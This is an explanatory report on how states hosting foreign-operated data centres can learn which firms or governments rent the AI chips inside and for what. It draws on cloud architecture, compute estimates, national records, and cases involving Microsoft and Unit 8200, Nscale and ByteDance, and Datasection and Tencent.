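# What host states can learn about who runs AI workloads in foreign-operated clouds

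## How does a shared cloud separate the machine from the customer?

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network. A company called the operator runs servers in a data centre, and customers elsewhere run their own programs on them. Artificial intelligence has made this business much larger. Developers need thousands of specialised AI chips at once for training (building a model from data), and more for inference (running the finished model to produce answers). Buying and housing that much equipment is expensive, so many developers rent it. Some rent from hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which operate very large general-purpose clouds in many countries. Others rent from neoclouds, newer operators that mainly rent out AI chips, often to a few large customers.

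Many operators also build data centres outside the country where they have their headquarters. The country where the data centre stands is the host state, and the country where the operator is headquartered is the home state. Host state officials can easily find the building, but they have a much harder time learning which firm or government is using the chips inside, and for what, partly because of how a cloud works.

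### From the login to the chip

A firm that wants to rent computing power in a data centre abroad first opens an account. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the account has two parts, according to Microsoft's documentation on isolation: a directory of the people and programs that may act for the customer, and a subscription, which is the billing relationship. The firm is now a tenant, a customer whose work runs on an operator's hardware. Its engineers log in, the directory checks their rights, and they order machines. They choose the type and region of the machines, but not the particular server.

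In a shared cloud, scheduling software assigns each customer's work to a machine. Azure's fabric controller keeps an inventory of the hardware, monitors its health and places each tenant's work on a machine with room for it. Microsoft describes the placement as almost impossible to predict at the level of the physical server. This helps security, because an attacker who wants to spy on another tenant must first get onto the same server. If a server fails, the controller restarts its work on another. A customer's work can therefore move between machines without any rewiring, and the operator's management software records where it is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes the same arrangement across the industry, with operators tracking which customer has which resources so that they can send bills.

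On an ordinary cloud server, the firm gets a virtual machine, a software version of a computer with its own operating system, rather than the physical machine. A program called the hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, divides it among several virtual machines and controls each one's access to the disk and network, so that one customer cannot read another's data. Strangers can therefore share a server without learning of each other. The firm starts its job inside its virtual machine, the general-purpose processor sends small programs to the AI chips, and the chips do the arithmetic.

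For rented infrastructure, Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* ends the operator's responsibility at the hypervisor. The customer is responsible for everything above it, and Microsoft does not inspect or monitor the applications that customers install there.

Staff roles follow a similar division. According to Microsoft's description of Azure's infrastructure, data centre engineers have standing access to the premises and hardware but no access to customer data. Engineers who diagnose faults in customers' systems can get temporary access to that data, and the teams that support Azure's services have no physical access to the hardware by default. Microsoft recruits its support engineers around the world, so they may be outside the host state. The staff an inspector would meet at the data centre could therefore identify a server but probably not the customer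 whose job is running on it.

### Whole machines and whole clusters

This kind of sharing matters most for small jobs. A company testing a model, or serving one to a few hundred people, may need only one chip or part of a server. *Workload Isolation*, NVIDIA's guidance for companies that build AI clouds, accepts that virtual machines meet most needs at a lower cost. It still recommends one tenant per server where possible, for security and because the chips in a server work together more efficiently that way.

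Some operators go further and rent out "bare metal", a whole server with no virtualisation, where the tenant is responsible for all the software. NVIDIA calls this the best isolation at the level of the single server. It costs the most and significantly reduces the access the operator may have. CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, does this. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of AI clouds by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that practically all of CoreWeave's customers take complete machines, usually with eight chips each, so the company has no reason to divide them. Because there is no hypervisor to guard the boundary between tenants, CoreWeave uses a separate processor on each server's network card to do so, which lets it keep control of the network after giving up control of the machine.

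According to the same comparison, CoreWeave's competitors Nebius and Crusoe also do not split their AI servers between customers, but they still use virtual machines because these make storage, backup and network isolation easier to manage. The presence of a virtual machine therefore does not show that two customers are sharing a chip.

Training a large model is the extreme case of dedicated hardware. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly over a fast internal network, and Heim and colleagues assume throughout that such work runs on single-tenant infrastructure. The tenancy can also be long. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives a weighted average length of five years for its committed contracts. A large tenant still shares the building, its power supply and the operator's management software with other customers, and perhaps some storage and the outer network. Nanos and colleagues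 also mention tenants that rent an entire data centre wholesale and so do not share even the building.

Virtualisation therefore explains only part of the separation, and the smaller part for the jobs a host state would most want to know about. When a cluster of 4,000 servers is dedicated to one customer, the operator can name the account that holds it without having to work out who is using which machine. The host state still cannot identify the customer, because the operator keeps that name in its billing and management systems and the racks look the same whoever is renting them.

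A dedicated cluster can still hold many jobs, so knowing who the tenant is does not show what the cluster is running at a given hour. The tenant usually runs its own scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, to share the servers among its teams. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI laboratories give their main training run top priority and keep a long queue of small experiments that can use any spare machines.

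### The chain of parties

Several parties may stand between the chip and whoever benefits from it, and each normally sees only its own neighbours.

| Party | What it does | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Leases out the hall, with power and cooling | The operator as leaseholder, and the site's total power draw |
| Operator | Runs the servers and rents them out | Which account holds which machines, and for how long |
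| Reseller | Rents capacity from an operator and rents it on | Its own customers, whom the operator may not see |
| Account holder | Signs the contract, pays, and runs the job | What the job is, and who logs in to its product |
| Beneficial owner | Ultimately owns or controls the account holder | Whatever it asks the account holder to tell it |
| End user | Uses the product, for instance a chatbot | The product, and rarely the data centre behind it |

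One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that trains models in its own data centre is the building owner, operator and account holder, and Heim and colleagues warn that there is then no independent operator to check what the developer reports.

Operators also rent from one another, which can lengthen the chain. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. CoreWeave's books would show Microsoft as the customer for that capacity. Only Microsoft's books would show whether it used a given cluster for its own models or passed it on to a customer of its own. Nanos and colleagues add that CoreWeave is one of the few neoclouds that has not supplemented its capacity with other companies' chips, which implies that most of its competitors have. A host state that asked an operator for its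 customer list might therefore receive the names of other cloud companies.

### Three links

Attribution means tying a piece of hardware to the people behind it and to the work it is doing. It takes three separate links:

- **Hardware to account:** which account is using these chips?
- **Account to beneficial owner:** which person, firm or state ultimately controls that account?
- **Account to workload:** what is the account computing? A workload is a computing job or set of jobs, such as training a model or serving its users.

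Operators can most reliably tell which account is using which hardware. Heim and colleagues note that customers can hardly alter the billing record of what they rented and for how long, and Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that operators already know from ordinary billing how much computing each customer uses. Operators are less certain who owns an account, because they rely heavily on names, addresses and payment details that the customer supplies, and a shell company can provide all of these. They can observe how hard the machines are working but do not normally read the customer's code or data. Confidential computing can prevent them from doing so by using hardware protection to keep both unreadable during processing.

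Establishing one link does little to establish the others. An operator may be quite sure that one account held 4,000 servers from March to May and still be wrong about who controls that account. It may also have a well-known company with audited financial statements as its customer and not know whether that company is training a new model or using an old one to answer questions.

### How much computing a cluster can do

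Billing records do allow one estimate that bears on the workload: the largest training run that the tenant could have carried out. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the formula is short:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait for data and for one another, and utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach.

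A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a since-revoked US executive order of 2023 required developers to report, would take about 32,500 Nvidia H100 chips if it lasted 90 days. That is a little over 4,000 servers with eight chips each. The estimate assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, so each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A run twice as long would need half as many chips, and faster chips would also reduce the number.

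The 40% utilisation is an assumption, and the chip count depends on it. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models count 370,000 hours of work on H100 chips as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. At the same peak speed, that implies a utilisation of about 49%, which would cut the estimate from 32,500 chips to roughly 26,400. Heim and colleagues assume a more cautious 34%, which gives about 38,200. However, their own count for the same 90-day run is around 60,000 chips, which fits a peak speed nearer 630 trillion FLOP per second than 989 trillion. A legal threshold based on a number of chips should therefore specify the speed and utilisation it assumes.

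The formula also gives only an upper limit, since a tenant with 32,500 chips for 90 days could have trained one very large model, twenty smaller ones, or none. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the EU's AI Act, describes both this hardware-based method and one that starts from the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts). A common rule multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. One of the Commission's examples fits this rule, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens coming to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. But an operator knows only the number of chips and hours, so it would have to ask the tenant for the parameter and token counts.

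A host state could want this information for several reasons. Its own law may depend on it. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). On the assumptions above, about 3,250 H100s would reach that threshold in 90 days. After an accident or an attack, investigators would need to trace the system back to whoever built or ran it, which Heim and colleagues give as one of the main purposes of keeping records. A host state may also have foreign policy reasons. Heim and Egan pointed out at the end of 2023 that US export controls stopped Chinese firms from buying certain AI chips but not from renting them remotely. A government with such chips on its soil may prefer to learn of such a tenant before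 the US government does. Knowing who uses its existing computing capacity would also help a government decide how much electricity to promise a data centre, or whether its own researchers can get enough computing power.

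## What do a host state's own records show?

A host state already receives a lot of paperwork about the data centres on its territory. Companies file it when they apply for planning permission and a grid connection, import servers and pay taxes. In some countries they also register with a cyber-security regulator or report their energy use. Each authority collects what it needs for its own job, and none needs to know which firm rents the chips.

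The table lists the main records, with examples from Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. None of them describes a workload.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | Does it identify a tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and licence files | Applicant, site layout, projected electricity use | Planning authorities; in Ireland also the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Only if the tenant is the applicant or the applicant mentions it |
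| Grid-connection file | Connecting company, maximum power | Network company | Only if the tenant holds the connection |
| Electricity metering | Electricity used by the whole site | Network company and supplier; in Ireland the EPA gets operators' figures | Only if the tenant pays the bill |
| Customs entries | Importer, sender, type, number and value of goods | Customs authority | Only if the tenant imports its own servers |
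| Company and tax filings | Owners, directors, accounts, taxable sales | Company registry and tax authority | Sometimes, but without saying which site the customer uses |
| Critical-infrastructure registration | Operator's identity and contact details | Dutch National Cyber Security Centre; under pending law, Ofcom in the UK | No |
| EU energy report | Owner, operator, location, power, energy, water, server capacity, data traffic | National authorities and the European Commission | No |

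### Planning, grid and meter records

A planning file can describe a data centre in detail before it is built. For The Journal's *Ireland's data centres aren't running at full capacity*, reporters went through thousands of pages of Irish planning documents and extracted the projected electricity use of future sites. They counted 15 large projects with permission, containing 45 data centres. But the applicant may be a property developer that has not yet found a tenant, in which case the file cannot name one. Local files may also be incomplete, since most new capacity in Britain will bypass local planning, as Alexander found in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (2026).

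The grid-connection file gives the maximum power a site may draw, which can be far more than it uses. For this reason, Pitso Tsibolane, a South African information-systems lecturer quoted in IT-Online's *SA’s data centre boom starts to raise questions* (2026), argues that grid planners need reports of actual consumption. South Africa has no official register of data centres, and the sources he cites put their number at 55, about 60 or 79.

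Data centre operators in Ireland tell the EPA how much electricity they plan to use when they apply for an industrial emissions licence, and the agency also receives figures for actual use. The Journal compared the two and found that data centres used 60% of the planned amount on average in 2025. Meta and Google used around 95%, Microsoft 81% and Amazon 51%, with one Amazon campus at 24%. Microsoft said that licence figures describe a fully built site running at maximum capacity and do not forecast any particular year. Anyone estimating Amazon's Irish computing capacity from its licence applications alone would therefore have overstated its electricity use by a factor of about two.

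Meter readings avoid that mistake. Large sites usually have meters that record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, and the network company keeps the readings. But the readings cover everything behind the meter, so a site with one customer can have the same bill as a site with a thousand, and in both cases the bill goes to the operator or landlord.

### Customs, company and tax records

Customs entries are the best evidence a host state holds of what the hardware is. A declaration normally lists the importer, the foreign sender, the value, the quantity and a commodity code. The code alone helps little, because the international system puts AI servers under the same heading as ordinary computers (8471). But the commercial invoice often gives the model, so a customs authority could count the AI chips entering the country fairly accurately by going through the invoices.

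Even a perfect count of imports would not reliably show who uses the servers, where they are or when they start running. The importer may be the operator, a server manufacturer or a distributor. Within the EU, servers that clear customs in Rotterdam can travel on to Dublin without another customs declaration, so Irish customs may have no record of them. Servers can also sit in a warehouse for months after they arrive. Customs also has no record of a cluster passing from one tenant to another, because no goods cross the border.

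Company registries identify an operator's owners, not its customers. The UK's register, for example, lists a company's directors and anyone who holds more than a quarter of its shares or votes. A local subsidiary's accounts may contain little about customers, because customers often sign with another company in the group, which then pays the subsidiary for running the site. International accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer accounts for a tenth or more of revenue, but they let the company withhold the customer's name. The figure given earlier for Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue came from a stock-market filing in the United States, the home state.

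Tax authorities come closest to holding a customer list. A company in the EU that sells services to businesses in other member states must regularly file a statement listing each customer's VAT number and the value of the sales. A cloud company's statement would identify many of its European business customers. But the company files it in the country where it is established, which may not be where the servers are. The statement also leaves out customers outside the EU and does not show which data centre served each customer. Tax secrecy rules generally limit what the tax office may share with other authorities.

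### Registers and energy reports

Some newer laws deal with data centres specifically. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centre operators, including foreign ones that provide the service in the UK, to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would apply to sites with a rated IT load (the power for computing equipment, excluding cooling) of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW for "enterprise" sites that a company runs only for its own needs. Registration would cover the operator's activities, ownership and key contacts. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee that operators would have to supply details such as names and addresses, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). Operators would also need to know how to contact their customers, because they would have to warn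 those affected by an incident, but these warnings would go to the customers rather than the regulator. The House of Commons was still considering amendments from the Lords on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The Netherlands already has a comparable register. According to The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026), the country's Cybersecurity Act took effect on 15 August 2026 and requires an estimated 8,100 organisations, as well as government bodies, to register on a portal run by the National Cyber Security Centre. The EU directive behind the Act covers data centre and cloud providers. Registration identifies the provider, but its customers have to register only if the Act also covers them.

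Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and about two-thirds of the country's 70 or so data centres will need a licence under it, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. A data centre needs a licence if its operations require at least 10 MW of electrical capacity or if its average annual revenue from users in Singapore reaches $100 million. The revenue test therefore does not count what foreign tenants pay, however much computing they use.

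The EU's energy reports contain the most technical detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Each year the operator reports the site's owner, operator and municipality, the power rating of its computing equipment, its energy and water use, and the volume of data entering and leaving. It must also classify the site as one of these types:

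- An **enterprise** data centre serves only the company that operates it.
- In a **colocation** data centre, customers install and manage their own servers.
- In a **co-hosting** data centre, customers use servers that the operator provides, which is the usual arrangement in a cloud.

The regulation defines "colocation customer" and "co-hosting customer" but does not require operators to name either. It also allows the operator of a colocation site to collect figures from its customers through an anonymous internal system. Operators report server capacity but not the number of AI chips. The capacity figure relies on a performance rating designed for ordinary servers, which operators may look up by the part number of the general-purpose processor. Data traffic is a weak clue to the workload, since a training run keeps most of its traffic inside the building. An annual total for all customers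 would rarely give a host state enough to act on.

National authorities can see the reports for sites in their own country, while the public sees only national and EU totals. Coverage is uneven. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch agency that collects the data lists 104 data centres, whereas the industry association counted 186 commercial ones above the size limit at the end of 2025. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists requested the data in all 27 member states. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* reports that some authorities refused, citing confidentiality, and others replied that they did not hold the information. In such a country, an AI regulator would first have to find out whether its own government held the reports.

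The Commission has drafted a labelling scheme that may slightly improve public access. It would grade every reporting site from A to G for energy and water efficiency. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*, each site's total consumption would remain confidential, and a Spanish member of the European Parliament objected to this in November 2026, while Parliament and the Council were still examining the scheme.

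### What a reading of 100 MW can mean

Suppose a host state combines its records and finds that one site drew a steady 100 MW for 90 days and that its servers contain Nvidia H100 chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kW, or just under 1.3 kW per chip. If cooling and other overhead bring this to 1.4 kW per chip, 100 MW is enough to run about 71,000 chips.

Under the assumptions used earlier for the compute formula, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the whole site could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

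That amount would be enough for one training run more than twice the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, or for 22 runs at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 22 runs could take place side by side, on about 3,250 chips each, or one after another, each using the whole site for about four days. They could belong to one company or to 22. The site might also have been used for no training, and instead have run a chatbot for the full 90 days. The electricity reading would be the same in every case if the chips were equally busy.

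The estimate also depends on the site's energy overhead. Engineers measure this as power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The EU's labels would give an A to sites at 1.15 or below and a G to those above 1.90, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). At 1.90, a 100 MW site could power only about 41,000 H100s, which could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An EU host can account for the overhead because operators report the energy for computing equipment separately. A host with only a grid-connection file has to guess the overhead, and without import records it may not know that the site contains AI chips.

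Annual figures also don't show when a site used its power. A site that runs at 100 MW for 90 days and hardly at all for the rest of the year uses about 216 GWh, roughly as much as if it ran at a quarter of that power all year. Low annual consumption, such as the 24% at one Amazon campus in Ireland, therefore does not rule out a large training run. Half-hourly readings would distinguish the two cases, but they would still combine all the tenants' use.

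The same arithmetic shows how much computing could escape the registration rules. A site just under the EU's 500 kW limit could power about 390 H100s and would need about two years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is low enough to cover large training runs. The UK Bill's limit for enterprise sites is much higher, at 10 MW. A company with just under that amount of its own equipment could run about 7,800 H100s and perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days without having to register the site. In Singapore, a site just below 10 MW that rented only to foreign customers could do nearly as much without meeting either test for a licence.

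### When one customer has the whole site

These records connect the building to its operator and the operator to its owners. At a shared site, they establish none of the three links in attribution. To connect the chips to an account, the host would need the operator's billing and management records. A later section covers the host's legal power to demand them.

A company that builds a data centre for its own use is much easier to identify. It may appear as the applicant in the planning file and as the customer on the electricity bill, and in the EU it reports the site as an enterprise data centre. If that classification is correct, all the hardware serves that company, which completes the first link. The company registry can help with the second link by showing who owns the company, as far as the ownership chain stays within registries the host can consult. The third link is still missing,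 because the host can calculate the largest run the company could have carried out there and compare it with what the company has announced, but cannot tell whether such a run took place.

A site that a neocloud rents entirely to one AI developer falls between these cases. The host's records would contain the neocloud's name, and the EU report would classify the site as co-hosting, as it would a cloud with thousands of customers. But if officials learned the tenant's name from a press release or a leaked contract, and knew that the tenant had the whole site, they could attribute all 71,000 chips to it. At a shared site, they could learn a customer's name and still not know how many of the chips it was using.

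## How have undisclosed tenants come to light?

In three cases since August 2025, journalists have reported on a foreign tenant that the cloud operator had not publicly disclosed. The tenants were an Israeli intelligence unit, using sites in the Netherlands and Ireland, and two Chinese companies, ByteDance in Norway and Tencent in Japan. The first public information did not come from the host state in any of these cases.

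### Unit 8200's recordings on Azure

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It reported that most of the data was held in the Netherlands and a smaller part in Ireland. Its sources, who included some Microsoft employees and Israeli officials, described a "customized and segregated area" for the unit within Azure, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). ComplexDiscovery, a site on legal technology, adds that people in the unit said the system could handle up to a million calls an hour, and that internal documents included a projection of hundreds of millions of dollars for Microsoft over five years.

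It was public knowledge that Unit 8200 belongs to the Israel Defense Forces, which answer to the Ministry of Defense, and that the ministry was Microsoft's customer. In a May 2025 statement, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold the ministry Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. Employees had raised concerns about the war in Gaza, and the company had reviewed the relationship by interviewing dozens of staff and reading documents. It reported finding no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service or that anyone had used its technology to harm people.

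In the May statement, Microsoft also said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. If The Guardian was right, the recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud, so neither limit explains why the review missed them. On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations, and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing the results of mass surveillance of civilians.

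Meanwhile Teunissen, a Dutch member of parliament for the Party for the Animals, had sent the government nine written questions. In August the economic affairs minister, Karremans, warned the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the answers would be late because several ministries had to agree on them. He answered on 23 September. The Tweede Kamer's record of the exchange, *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), is the fullest account by any host government in the three cases.

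Teunissen asked whether Microsoft's data centre in Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, held the recordings. Karremans replied that he could not judge. Dutch law does not oblige data centre providers to tell the authorities what type of data they store, and Microsoft had not done so. His ministry had asked the company, which also could not confirm whether the recordings were there. Asked whether he would investigate, Karremans said that the government needs a legal basis to examine data that third parties keep in a data centre, and that he did not have one. He also knew of no contracts, security arrangements or oversight mechanisms for foreign military and intelligence data in Dutch data centres.

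Karremans pointed to two other routes. Prosecutors could open a criminal investigation if someone had used servers on Dutch soil to commit an offence. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting companies to act promptly against illegal content once they know of it, although governments may not oblige them to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. Authorities in the member state where a company has its main EU establishment supervise its compliance, and Karremans noted that the data centre can be in a different country. For Microsoft, the supervising state is Ireland.

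Two days later, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The evidence concerned the Israeli ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

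Smith said that Microsoft's reviewers had worked from the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the ministry's files. He thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He did not claim that Microsoft was technically unable to open the files.

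The statement does not name Unit 8200 or mention Ireland, so the Irish part of the story still rests on The Guardian's reporting. Evidence that a ministry used storage in a country also does not show what it stored there. SC Media, a cyber-security news site, reported that the review had confirmed mass surveillance, which goes further than Smith did.

Together, the minister's answer and Smith's statement suggest that the Dutch government asked Microsoft the wrong question. It asked about the content of the data, which Microsoft had promised not to look at. It could instead have asked whether the Israeli Ministry of Defense rented storage in the Netherlands, and how much, which Microsoft could answer from its business records. The answer would not have established what the ministry was doing, but Karremans could have reported it to parliament. Microsoft might not have answered voluntarily,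 however.

### ByteDance's subsidiary at Glomfjord

The second case concerns AI chips rented to an undisclosed customer. Nscale is a neocloud based in London with a site at Glomfjord in northern Norway. It rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The newspaper found that the rental was legal under the US export controls of the time.

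Spring brought in $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, or 73%. When Nscale filed for a share offering in the United States in 2026, the prospectus named neither Spring nor ByteDance. Spring's name appeared only in a supporting document, a $105 million loan agreement with the Australian bank Macquarie. The loan and $35 million in equity had helped pay for Nvidia chips. The Financial Times connected Spring to ByteDance, and *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed the newspaper's findings on 23 September.

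So at least two companies besides ByteDance and its subsidiary had known for some time. Nscale knew who Spring's parent was because it had a third party check both companies. Macquarie knew too, and required Nscale to watch for suspicious use of the chips as a condition of the loan. Some potential investors had notice even earlier. In April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) reported a "pending partnership" between Nscale and ByteDance, based on an offering document that Bloomberg had seen. An official could have read this almost 17 months before the Glomfjord story. But the article described unbuilt data centres around the world, and a pending deal is weak evidence about who is using a particular hall in Norway.

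With 2,304 B200 chips running at 40% utilisation, Spring could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, passing the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about eight weeks. This estimate uses a B200's peak speed of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, a little over twice that of an H100. None of the reports establishes whether ByteDance was training models at Glomfjord or serving users of existing ones.

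The cluster would also have been hard to pick out from the electricity bill. If the chips were in standard eight-chip servers, the cluster had 288 of them, which drew a little over 4 MW at most. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gives the site's capacity as 30 MW.

It is unknown whether the Norwegian authorities knew about Spring before September 2026. The Norwegian public heard of it when Seglsten (2026) reported the Financial Times's findings in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*.

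ByteDance was already known in Norway as a user of data centres. According to *Despite Plenty Of Renewable Energy, Data Centers Split Norwegian Society* (Kayser-Bril and Leer-Salvesen, 2026), TikTok has 50,000 servers in a 90 MW facility near Oslo. The Norwegian company Green Mountain built the site for TikTok, and the ammunition manufacturer Nammo made headlines in 2023 by revealing that TikTok had received electricity that Nammo needed. At Glomfjord, the same corporate group could go unnoticed because it rented machines in somebody else's data centre through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

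In November 2026 the Norwegian government announced that it would restrain the growth of data centres. The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026) reports that ministers feared an energy deficit and rising prices. The grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving connections for new data centres until a licensing scheme is ready. The scheme will favour sites that serve defence, health care and other critical services, so officials will presumably have to ask applicants whom they intend to serve. That would be new information for the state, but it would learn little about tenants who arrive later, because applicants would answer before construction.

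More of Nscale's Chinese business became public over the following weeks. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that a new US rule would require Nscale to get an American licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. On 1 December, the Financial Times, citing internal documents and people familiar with the arrangements, described agreements with Chinese customers for at least 30 MW of computing capacity, worth around $3 billion. Tencent had agreed to rent about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at a site in Indonesia that Nscale expects to complete in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. Those chips would take up nearly half of the site's initial 24 MW, according to Boursorama's *Nscale sous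 surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*.

Indonesia has learned of a tenant before the chips are running, which gives its government time to ask questions if it wants to. Iceland has learned that the beneficial owner, ByteDance, is already there, but not much else. Computer Weekly lists a planned Nscale deployment of about 4,600 chips at Keflavik and separate leased space elsewhere in the country, and the Hindustan Times account does not specify which of these ByteDance uses or how many chips it has.

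### Tencent's chips in Osaka

Datasection, a Tokyo company, sold marketing services until 2024, when it moved into AI data centres. In July 2025 it signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips for a site near Osaka. The chips reached Japan in August. Soon afterwards Datasection signed a second contract, worth $800 million, for a site in Sydney. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

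In December 2025, Barron's and the Financial Times both reported that the customer was Tencent. Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Benzinga (2025) reports that the Financial Times also cited people familiar with the matter. ServerNews reports that Tencent was the only customer at the Osaka site and had reserved most of Datasection's first 15,000 chips for three years.

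Datasection has never confirmed this. When asked about Tencent, its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable, which was quoting Barron's. Tencent said only that its use of cloud services was transparent and legal, according to a repost on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The identification is therefore less certain than in the Norwegian case, where a loan agreement names Spring.

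According to the reports, the contract also ran through an intermediary, the Tokyo firm NowNaw, to protect client data. If they are right, Datasection's books might show a Japanese customer for a Japanese site. A host official who obtained the customer list would have found nothing foreign on it and might well have stopped looking. Datasection evidently knew more, since it advertised its customer's size to investors.

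It is unclear what the Japanese government knew, and ServerNews quotes no Japanese official. It reports that Datasection was taking measures to stay clear of certain Japanese laws, including those on foreign exchange, but this does not show whether the company had any contact with a ministry about its customer. Ishihara said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the chips, but Datasection's statement is the only evidence for the approval. If the statement is true, an American agency looked at the project, though it is unknown whether the agency was told about Tencent.

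The political reaction also came from America. *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mentions concern among US lawmakers but also notes that the arrangement did not violate current rules. A computer wrote that summary and the OECD does not endorse it, but Nvidia took the same view of the law. Its spokesperson told Barron's that the export rules "by design" allow approved firms to build clouds outside the controlled countries.

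### What kept the tenants hidden

The cases differ in the fact that was missing. Each column below follows one tenant.

| | Unit 8200 | ByteDance | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Microsoft, a hyperscaler | Nscale, a neocloud | Datasection, a neocloud |
| Customer on the contract | Israel's Ministry of Defense | Spring (SG) Pte Ltd | Reportedly NowNaw |
| Already public | That the ministry used Azure | That a ByteDance deal was pending | The number of chips and the price |
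| Not public | The unit, the location and the use | The tenant at Glomfjord and its use | The tenant and its use |
| Did the host government know? | The minister could not tell | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first case involves a hyperscaler. The Guardian described stored recordings and AI services that processed them, not a known training run. Once Microsoft checked its records, it readily established that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, even though one would expect the technical separation described earlier to matter most in a large shared cloud. Microsoft did not know what was in the files because it had chosen not to read them.

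In the other two cases, ordinary commercial arrangements, not virtualisation, concealed the tenant: a subsidiary with a bland name, an intermediary, a confidential contract, and a prospectus that omitted the name of a customer who accounted for 73% of revenue. In Osaka there was reportedly only one customer, so there was no other to confuse it with. An inspector would have learned more from one page of the loan file than from all the racks at Glomfjord.

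A duty to identify customers would therefore have helped these hosts to very different degrees. Norway would have learned the name Spring and, if the duty extended to owners, ByteDance. Japan would have learned only the name NowNaw, unless Datasection also had to find out who was behind it. The Netherlands would have learned that the customer was "Israel's Ministry of Defense", which Microsoft had already acknowledged publicly, but nothing about the phone calls.

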